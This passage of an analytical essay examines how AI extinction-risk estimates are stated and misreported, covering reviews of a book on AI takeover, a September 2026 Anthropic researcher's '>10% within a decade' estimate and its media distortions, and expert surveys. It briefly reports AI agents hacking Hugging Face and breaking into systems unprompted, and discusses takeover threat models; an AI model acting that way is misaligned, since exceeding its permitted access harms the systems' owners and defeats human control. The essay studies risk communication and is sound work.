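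MacAskill objected partly to the book's possible consequences. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in the general range of 1 to 40 percent and favours doing many helpful things at once, including some that would slow AI down. He feared that readers would neglect these easier measures, or decide that a decades-long ban will never happen and give up. He said this would not justify misleading anyone about one's views, and he was unsure whether the book did more good than harm. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complained that the book passes over how many worried researchers disagree with it. Most of those researchers, she wrote, are much less convinced that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity.

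Others disliked how the book makes its case. Transformer's *Book Review* said it ought to be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. The programmer John Pressman objected to the many parables, writing that an urgent threat does not begin with "Once Upon a Time". Robinson thought too much of the authors' confidence came from delivery rather than evidence. The New York Times reviewer was harsher and less careful, complaining that the book fails to define "superintelligence" and "intelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the definitions are on pages 4 and 20.

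### Is the title reasonable?

Arnold defended the title on the grounds that the authors believe it is literally true, so critics can't fairly accuse them of exaggerating. He was less sure himself, putting the chance that everyone would die if someone built such an AI at about 60 percent, and the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at about 80. He compared the title to an imaginary 1950s book called "Nuclear War Would Kill Us All", which he thinks would have been wrong but not unreasonable to write. But he thought the book should at least have mentioned that much of the authors' confidence comes from MIRI's own failed attempts to solve the problem.

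Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, agreed that the authors had acted reasonably given their beliefs, but thought they had made their position needlessly easy to attack. He argued that a claim of more than 98 percent is very hard to defend on a question this uncertain, while a claim of more than 20 percent is much easier to defend and supports many of the same conclusions. thezvi, who strongly recommends the book, would have titled it "If Anyone Builds It, [Probably] Everyone Dies". An editor or interviewer would have found it hard to drop a hedge from the title, but "probably" would have understated what the authors believe, because most people use the word for chances well below 98 percent.

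Soares found it weird that people in AI call him overconfident, when they could say that they have more hope than he does but that the work is still far too dangerous. He also found it weird that someone can give the technology they are building a 25 percent chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone building it, including them, were stopped.

This is a fair complaint about AI developers. A 25 percent chance of killing everyone would end almost any other project, and a developer who quotes that figure shouldn't treat Soares's higher one as the main problem. But the complaint doesn't show that his figure is right, and it assumes that the exact figure hardly affects what people should do. MacAskill's objection suggests that it does. If disaster is nearly certain without a ban, smaller safety measures are mostly a waste of effort, but if the risk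 is 10 percent and several cheap measures could each remove part of it, a campaign that teaches people to ignore those measures could make things worse.

### Sales and endorsements

Soon after publication, the book was eighth among nonfiction books on Apple Books and second in Britain, and thezvi expected it to reach the New York Times bestseller list. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, the actor Stephen Fry and several former national security officials.

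Some endorsers recommended the book without accepting its thesis. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's joint AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to human extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. Bernanke recommended the book as an account of risks that AI "could pose". Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said only that exploring these possibilities helps bring important questions to light.

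Sales are even weaker evidence of belief. People buy books to argue with them, or because a podcast made them curious, and many never finish them. The 4.8-star rating on Amazon comes only from people who cared enough to leave one. Some buyers already agreed with the book. One of them hadn't planned to buy it because he accepted its premise and didn't expect reading it to change what he did, but he then bought ten copies, most of them for his public library.

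## The "more than 10%" extinction estimate of September 2026

The extinction warning that was widely reported in September 2026, a year after Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs, began as two posts on X by two researchers at Anthropic. One post gave a deadline but no probability, and the other gave a probability for a different time window. Within two days, some outlets had combined them into a forecast that neither researcher had made.

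### Two posts and two time windows

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of the thread in which he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

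Coxon reported what other people believe and gave no probability. Readers had to infer one from the word "could", which people interpret very differently, as Kucharski's quiz showed.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where he works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company really do believe AI could kill everyone. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In a second post he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

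Hubinger's sentence is a better public forecast than most because it specifies an event, a probability and a time window, and he presents it as his own judgement. But he didn't say whether he was assuming that companies keep racing or that governments step in. And ">10%" has no upper limit, so it could mean 11 percent or 60 percent.

Hubinger also made a mix-up likely. He quoted a post containing Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", called the post correct, and then wrote "within the next decade". Coxon's phrase means the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts decades, while Hubinger's runs to September 2036. Hubinger also switched from "we" to "I" from one sentence to the next.

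A third researcher, Samuel Marks, then wrote that developers think AI might lead to extinction or "similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. By the next morning, journalists had three time windows, two versions of the event and one numerical estimate to report.

### How the estimate changed

Axios began its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade". This was true of Coxon's warning but not of Hubinger's, which covered a period extending well into the 2030s. The report then quoted all three posts accurately, so anyone who read on could have seen the difference.

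The biggest change came on 10 September. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, changed its time window to "by 2030" and dropped "more than". The key points directly below the headline attribute the estimate to Hubinger and give the correct window.

Even Shendruk (2026), who criticized the estimate in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, changed its date. She quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" in her second sentence, but a few paragraphs later she referred to "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030". She had no reason to make the estimate more frightening, since she argued that readers should ignore it, so the two phrases are probably just easy to confuse.

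On the PBS NewsHour, Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon, changed Hubinger's "I" to "we". According to a transcript from the public television station TPT, he summarised the posts as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" of extinction within a decade. He kept the time frame and the "more than", but a viewer would have thought that Anthropic's researchers shared the estimate. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) did the opposite with Coxon's words, presenting what he had said AI's builders believe as what "he believes".

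Other headlines omitted the time frame. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* included the number and the speaker, but "within the next decade" appeared only in the text. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* omitted both the number and the time frame, which appeared in the article. Open's *'AI could kill us all'* quoted Coxon without his time frame.

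The CBS headline also attaches the percentage to "could" instead of "will". Hubinger was sure that AI *could* kill everyone, and put the chance that it *will* at more than 10 percent. "A more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans" is literally a much weaker claim, though I doubt many readers took it that way.

Some retellings clearly made the warnings milder. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion. Fortune (2026) and PBS both carried a sentence saying that, according to Coxon, "some working on AI development" feared AI might "threaten human life" before the end of the decade. Coxon had written "the people building AI", without "some", and his phrase "kill us all" is much stronger than "threaten human life", which can describe dangers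 far short of extinction.

Others presented the estimate as a calculation or a threat. According to the subtitle of *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026), AI's builders "have already calculated the odds", although Hubinger had written "I personally think" and shown no calculation. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport treated the posts as a threat in the title of his reply, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

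Several outlets reported the estimate accurately. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the number, "in the next 10 years" and the speaker in its headline, although it had the same misplaced "could" as CBS. A line below the headline compared the odds to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) distinguished Coxon's account of what others believe from Hubinger's personal view. A news report in Fortune (2026) quoted Hubinger's full sentence, and International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also included his follow-up about present models.

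CBS News and Tom's Hardware both quoted the estimate in full but left out Hubinger's follow-up statement that the present risk is low. Adams and colleagues had similarly found that health news kept caution more often when it was part of the main claim than when it was in a separate caveat. Hubinger had put "I personally", ">10%" and "within the next decade" in one sentence, so a reporter who quoted it kept all three, but had to quote a second post to include his statement about the present risk.

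No outlet seems to have published a correction of the shifted dates by early October.

### What 2030 does to the number

Moving the deadline from 2036 to 2030 more than doubles the yearly risk that the sentence implies, though it doesn't make the sentence sound more forceful.

If we assume, for illustration, that the risk is the same every year and totals 10 percent over ten years, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9. The chance of getting through any one year is the tenth root of 0.9, about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is just over 1 percent. The end of 2030 is about 4.3 years after Hubinger's post. The chance of getting through that period is 0.9895 to the power of 4.3, about 0.956, so the risk by the end of 2030 is about 4.4 percent.

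By the same method, a 10 percent risk by the end of 2030 would be about 2.4 percent a year and about 22 percent over ten years.

| What the speaker means | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 | By September 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 3.4% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 7.8% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% by the end of 2029 | 10% | 13% | 27% |

Hubinger gave no such distribution, and a constant rate fits his stated view badly because he rates today's risk as low and fears a system that doesn't exist yet. He presumably expects the danger to rise steeply if that system arrives. His estimate for 2030 should be close to zero if he thinks superintelligence is impossible before 2031, but most of his 10 percent may fall before 2030 if he expects it in 2028. He said "more than", so he might agree with the 2030 version, but he didn't say so and readers couldn't have worked it out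 from his posts.

### Coxon's interviews

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Hubinger's reply had 37.2 million views in the copy included in Gary Marcus's response, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). One person can account for several views, but many people who saw the deadline in Coxon's post evidently never saw the percentage in Hubinger's reply.

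Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Forlini thinks Coxon drew more attention partly because of his "authoritative confidence" and Hubinger's quick agreement. That would fit the confidence heuristic, but a lot else had changed, as OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and Americans had turned against data centres. Lichtenberg adds that repetition alone can make a claim seem plausible, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Sharma.

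Coxon began a media tour on the day he posted. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027. This is earlier than the date in his thread, but it refers to a different event. People could lose control of AI in 2027 and die years later, or they could survive, whether or not they regained control.

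On CNN the next day, he qualified his warning in an interview with Anderson Cooper. TVN24's *Odszedł z giganta i alarmuje. "Zaistnieje ryzyko, że wszyscy możemy wyginąć"* reports him as saying that there is no risk of extinction at the moment. He said present models could break into systems and perhaps do serious damage to infrastructure, but aren't intelligent enough to outwit humanity. He added that recursive self-improvement might well happen in the near future, and that a phase in which everyone could die would follow.

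People who heard the interview summarised it in nearly opposite ways. TMZ led by saying that nobody has to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". Marcus wrote that Coxon was telling viewers the human species might not be here in five years. Both summaries are defensible, because Coxon thinks the risk is nil today but could be serious within a few years, and it is hard to shorten that forecast without dropping half of it.

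When the host of NPR's All Things Considered asked for specifics (*Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue*, 2026), Coxon described an AI that could hack any device, do biological research far beyond human scientists and control every robot at once. He said that if there is "even a tiny chance" of such an AI going rogue, it could utterly dominate people. "Tiny" sounds far smaller than 10 percent, but he was probably arguing that the stakes justify action whatever the odds, rather than estimating them. He offered the Hugging Face attack as "concrete proof" that an AI could decide to go rogue. The attack is good evidence that AI agents will break into systems without being told to, but it doesn't show that they could defeat humanity, and Coxon had said on CNN that today's models can't.

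Other interviews conveyed a mood more than a forecast. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"* quotes him as saying that AI's development "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'". He told WIRED that it was "crunch time for humanity". In *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Gonzales (2026) recounted that interview and kept the warning conditional, writing that AI could become extraordinarily dangerous if developers fail to solve basic safety problems.

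Coxon first gave a number on 11 September, on *TMZ Live*. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reported that he sees a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years unless AI companies get things in check. This matched the 10 percent in Chen's headline of the day before, but not its date of 2030. His figure and Hubinger's can't safely be counted as two independent estimates, because he may have adopted the number that everyone was asking him about.

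Coxon described a risk that he hoped the companies would reduce, and he gave no date for human extinction. But TMZ promised in its headline to reveal "when", and a second headline read "Here's How Much Time We Have!!!" Someone who gives a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years thinks humanity is nine times as likely to survive the period as to die out.

### Amodei and the roll of the dice

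That weekend Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what probability he would give. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he wouldn't name a figure. He argued that a percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do. He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right paths, but on the wrong one it "could be even higher than that", referring to the estimate in Cooper's question.

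Amodei had been less reluctant a year earlier. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) at an Axios event in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That outcome could include disasters short of extinction, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's. Shendruk nevertheless defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, then lists Amodei at 10 to 25 percent in a table of p(doom) values.

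Amodei's objection is partly right, because a single percentage can make people feel that they are waiting for a die to land, with odds they can't change. But his argument supports giving two numbers rather than none. A doctor can tell a smoker the risk of lung cancer if he quits and the risk if he doesn't, without implying that cancer is a matter of luck.

The two numbers also combine into one overall risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent on the right path and 40 percent on the wrong one. Someone who thinks the two paths equally likely should put the overall risk at 21 percent. To reach Amodei's old figure of 25 percent, that person would have to think the wrong path about 60 percent likely. The 25 percent figure alone doesn't show whether the speaker fears a dangerous technology or expects people to handle it badly.

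Most of Cooper's viewers don't run an AI company or a government, so it is reasonable for them to ask about the overall risk. The question is more awkward for Amodei, because he runs one of the companies that will choose the path and would be putting odds partly on his own choices. But he doesn't control what OpenAI, Google or any government does.

In a 2020 interview, *Is humanity prepared to handle catastrophic threats?* (Pethokoukis), Toby Ord gave the best reason for naming a figure. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. If he had written only that there is "a grave risk", he said, people wouldn't have known whether he meant something like 1 in 1,000. Amodei's "very low" is unclear in the same way, since it could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in 100,000, and a voter might accept only the smaller risk.

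International Business Times Australia also simplified his answer, even though he refused to give a number. According to its headline, he fears that AI could threaten humanity "this decade", but his quoted answer about the odds includes no date.

Paul Christiano, an influential AI safety researcher, also gave no percentage that week. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and warning that "most people could die". The deaths of most people would not be extinction, the word used in Semafor's headline.

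### Is the number worth anything?

Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" because it can't be based on records of past events, as weather forecasts and air-safety figures are. She also pointed out that averaging many experts' hunches only produces another hunch.

Jake Gold, an engineer who helped build the social network Bluesky, is more worried about how the public will interpret the estimate (*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold, 2026). He accepts that technical people use probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, but argues that most people, including journalists, will mistake "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, for an expert estimate based on data. He notes that Hubinger left college only in 2019 and that no established field has a record of predicting such events. He wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong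 without giving numbers.

Both critics are right that Hubinger's figure rests on judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has worked on AI for decades, would agree. He has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but Axios quotes him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". This also weakens Gold's point about age, because Hinton's much longer career hasn't given him better data.

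But leaving the number out has drawbacks that Gold doesn't consider. Coxon's original post had no percentage, as Gold recommends, and readers had to guess whether "could" meant 1 percent or 50. Hubinger's number ruled out the lowest of those guesses, and the words "I personally think" made it an honest description of a belief. A better version would have kept the number and briefly stated its basis, for example "this is a judgement, and I have no model behind it". The experiments on trust show little about how an audience would react to that statement, but it would address Gold's complaint that a percentage implies evidence.

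Other critics objected to how little Coxon had disclosed. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he hadn't revealed any non-public information about the companies. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted emails, screenshots or a proposed law. Axios's editors called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". This is a fair complaint about the accusation that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, which documents could support. It is less fair to Hubinger's estimate, because no leaked email could establish a 10 percent chance of extinction, and human survival to 2036 would be only weak evidence against it.

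### Marcus's reply to Cooper

Marcus responded to the CNN interview on 10 September with an article titled "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030". Neither researcher had said that it would. Someone who accepted the constant-rate figure of 4.4 percent by the end of 2030 could agree with the title, since people often say that something isn't going to happen when they think it's unlikely. Marcus went further in the article and told readers that they needn't worry about the scenario at all, though he didn't give a probability either.

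He was fairer to Coxon than the title suggests. He defended Coxon against false claims about his career and against an unsupported thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative. He also thought Coxon was well placed to report what people inside the two companies believe, and he took Hubinger's reply as corroboration. But he doubted that these people know much about the world outside their technical work, and without that knowledge they may misjudge whether their fears are justified.

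Marcus's main argument is that even if a superintelligent AI wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how that leads to everyone's death. He said he had never seen anyone do this well, and that Coxon hadn't tried.

Killing everyone is harder than seizing power or killing most people, so a forecaster should give extinction a lower probability than a takeover. Marks had allowed for "similarly bad outcomes", and Christiano wrote of "most people". Hubinger wrote "all humans", so his estimate is the most exposed to Marcus's objection. He may have meant "all humans" strictly, or used it loosely for catastrophe in general. Defenders of the estimate could reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that you can expect to lose to a stronger opponent without foreseeing its moves. That is a reason to expect defeat, but it leaves open whether the winner would kill everyone.

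### The charge of marketing

Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching public share listings, and some people suspected a sales pitch. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Critics cited by Axios said the companies were exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them over smaller rivals.

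Coxon had anticipated this and wrote in his thread that it was "not a marketing stunt". The next day he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. (Forlini, citing Axios, wrote that Coxon gave up his shares, which makes it sound as if he already owned them.) Leaving before the equity vested is good evidence that he believes his forecast, though it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

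Hubinger still works at Anthropic, so his defence against the charge that the warnings are a stunt has to come from what he wrote. Admitting that a company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build is unlikely to impress investors, although some might hear only that the technology will be very powerful. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. Axios's reporters said that dozens of people inside the AI companies had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. I think the evidence that these warnings are sincere is much stronger than the evidence that they are a stunt.

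Marcus's version of the charge doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere. He thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" each time someone says AI will kill everyone. But he doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, which investors would have noticed anyway. Coxon's thread also fits the theory poorly, because he suggested that preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities, and shareholders wouldn't want to hear that before a listing.

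## Expert surveys on AI catastrophe and their headlines

Hubinger spoke only for himself, so a reader may want to know how many other AI researchers agree with him. Journalists usually answer with a survey, but a survey collects hundreds or thousands of different answers, and the journalist has to choose which number to report.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The claim came from a survey that AI Impacts ran between June and August 2022. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists notable citations of the results, including five pieces in the New York Times.

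For the main question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. Of those who answered, 48 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it no chance.

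Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thought "extremely bad" was too ambiguous, so she added a more explicit question in two versions. In one, she asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 percent. In the other, she asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10 percent.

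"Half give at least 10 percent" restates that last median, which also means that half gave 10 percent or less. AI Impacts put these questions to a subset of participants and does not report how many answered each. Since each member of the subset got only one version, no more than a few hundred people can have answered any one of them.

The 10 percent is also odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, since different people answered the two versions, or that a more specific story feels more probable. The 48 percent from the main question gives the popular claim some independent support, but an "extremely bad" outcome needn't be extinction.

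"Disempowerment" doesn't necessarily mean extinction, since people could lose all say over their future and still be alive. But in her post announcing the results, Grace (2022) described the new questions as being "about human extinction explicitly", so the shortening began with the survey's author. Three years later, she wrote more carefully in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods that nobody knows how much of the probability participants meant for literal extinction, that some evidence suggests it was little, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

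People can misunderstand the median too. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts warns that "median 5%" refers to the person in the middle of the range of opinion, and doesn't mean that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 1, 5, 14 and 50 percent. The median is 5 and the mean is 14, as in the real survey. A journalist could truthfully write that the typical researcher says 5 percent, that the average is 14, that two in five say at least 10, or that one in five sees no risk. Readers of any one of these statements would not learn that one researcher put the risk at 50 percent.

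At the start of the questionnaire, AI Impacts told participants that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties" and asked only for their "current best guesses".

### One set of answers, many headlines

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (15 percent). The survey kept both explicit questions and added a third, which asked about extinction or disempowerment "within the next 100 years". The 1,321 people who got the general question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median was 10 percent for the loss-of-control question and 5 percent for the 100-year question. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as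 bad as extinction.

Newspapers and websites reported this result in different ways in early 2024. Gizmodo wrote that researchers said there was a 5 percent chance of human extinction, and The Independent titled a video *Chance that AI could cause humans to go extinct, scientists say*. Both wordings suggest that scientists had worked out a figure together. IFLScience called the 5 percent a mean, though the mean was about three times as high.

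VentureBeat wrote that, depending on the question, roughly half of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, but the survey's figure was for *at least* 10 percent. The difference matters because people who guess probabilities like round numbers. Many respondents probably answered exactly 10 percent, so the share who gave more could be well below half.

The Independent also reported that 48 percent of participants saw a 5 percent chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes. That figure covered only the some 68 percent of participants who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent of whom still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The Independent therefore left out one of the survey's more interesting findings, which is that hope and worry often go together.

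Time (2024) described the result more accurately than Gizmodo, in only a few more words. It reported that a majority saw "at least" a 5 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe outcomes, which makes clear that 5 percent was a minimum and that the estimate covered more than extinction.

Academic writers also choose which numbers to report. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reports "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The mean is correct, but it is nearly three times the median, and the wording again omits "disempowerment", which the survey question included.

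The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the 2023 survey in 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* told readers that researchers had released it "this month". By then AI Impacts had already collected newer answers, in which the forecast date was 2042 instead of 2047.

### Who replies to a survey

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023 never replied. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers who email her. She speculated that the people who do reply are more junior, or keen to be heard. The article's headline is much firmer than her speculation. A reader who commented on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Grace's summary of the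 results, suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey.

Grace has a fairly strong reply. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of people who answered one question reached the end, so they weren't quitting when extinction came up. Among those who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5 percent, and people with a special interest in the danger can't have produced that number.

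This makes the survey more likely to reflect what AI researchers in general would say, but it also makes their answers look less expert. If someone who can't remember thinking about the question gives the same figure as the field as a whole, the figure probably doesn't come from knowledge that only AI researchers have.

Smaller surveys also make headlines. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* led with the nearly 40 percent who wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, led with the more than half who wanted to slow or stop it. A headline could instead have said that 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29 percent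 expected it to be bad. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move any of these figures by up to about ten percentage points. Cybernews also asked how "plausible" it was that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 30 percent said "very", which can't be converted into a probability.

### Answers from 2024, news in 2026

AI Impacts collected answers to its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (roughly, "It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, or 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

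The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The headline "Researchers' estimate of doom doubles" would therefore be accurate but a poor summary of the results. When people answer in round numbers, the median tends to jump from one round number to another. Across all three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. If two in every hundred had written 5 instead of 10, the combined median would have been below 10. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, though the lower response rate makes this less certain.

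Portfolio presented the survey as evidence that the fears in the news were years old and not a media panic, and it is good evidence for that. But it doesn't measure what researchers thought in September 2026, because they answered before *AI 2027* came out and long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The survey also probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

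The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a video series. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative.

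Other answers in the fourth survey suggested less fear among researchers. Asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. More of them were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83 percent) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46 percent). Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main worry. These results are consistent with a median estimate of a 10 percent chance of disaster, because a researcher can believe that estimate and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

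Wording affected the dates even more than the risks. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

### Panels built for forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, recruits superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, as well as specialists. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, members of both groups estimated the chances of several catastrophes by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. The median estimate for human extinction caused by AI was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and about 3 percent among AI experts. IDM's *AI Risks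 Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* attributes the 3 percent figure to the tournament as a whole. A headline could give either figure as the forecasters' estimate, but the tournament's main finding is the eightfold gap between the two groups.

The tournament's researchers also found that the form of a question can matter more than who answers it. They gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys, because somebody who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also points out that nobody seems to have replicated the result. But researchers who rarely think about tiny probabilities could easily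 give answers several times too high, even if they aren't off by a factor of a million.

In spring 2026 the institute asked a newer panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of the world's population. Insider.gr reported the following medians from a Bloomberg article.

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
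| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Hubinger put the chance of *everyone* dying within ten years at more than 10 percent. The median expert in this survey gave a fifth of that probability to a much smaller disaster over more than twice the time. Reporters who quoted Hubinger in September could have used this comparison to show how far his estimate is from those of other specialists. It would have served readers better than the AI Impacts surveys, which set no deadline in their general question and count disempowerment even without deaths.

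A panel that used a looser definition of catastrophe gave much more alarming estimates. In a study published in June 2026, MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 were more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The death threshold is far below 10 percent of the world's population, which is about 800 million people. Readers who take "experts warn of AI catastrophe by 2030" to mean extinction are therefore misreading the forecast.

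### Three figures in one column

In September 2026 The Irish Times ran a column about Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and author of *Prophecy*, a book about prediction and power. The column opened with Hubinger's estimate, but moved it to 2030 and attributed it to Anthropic's "whistleblower". It then listed three other estimates without naming the studies behind them.

| Estimate | Event | Deadline | Respondents |
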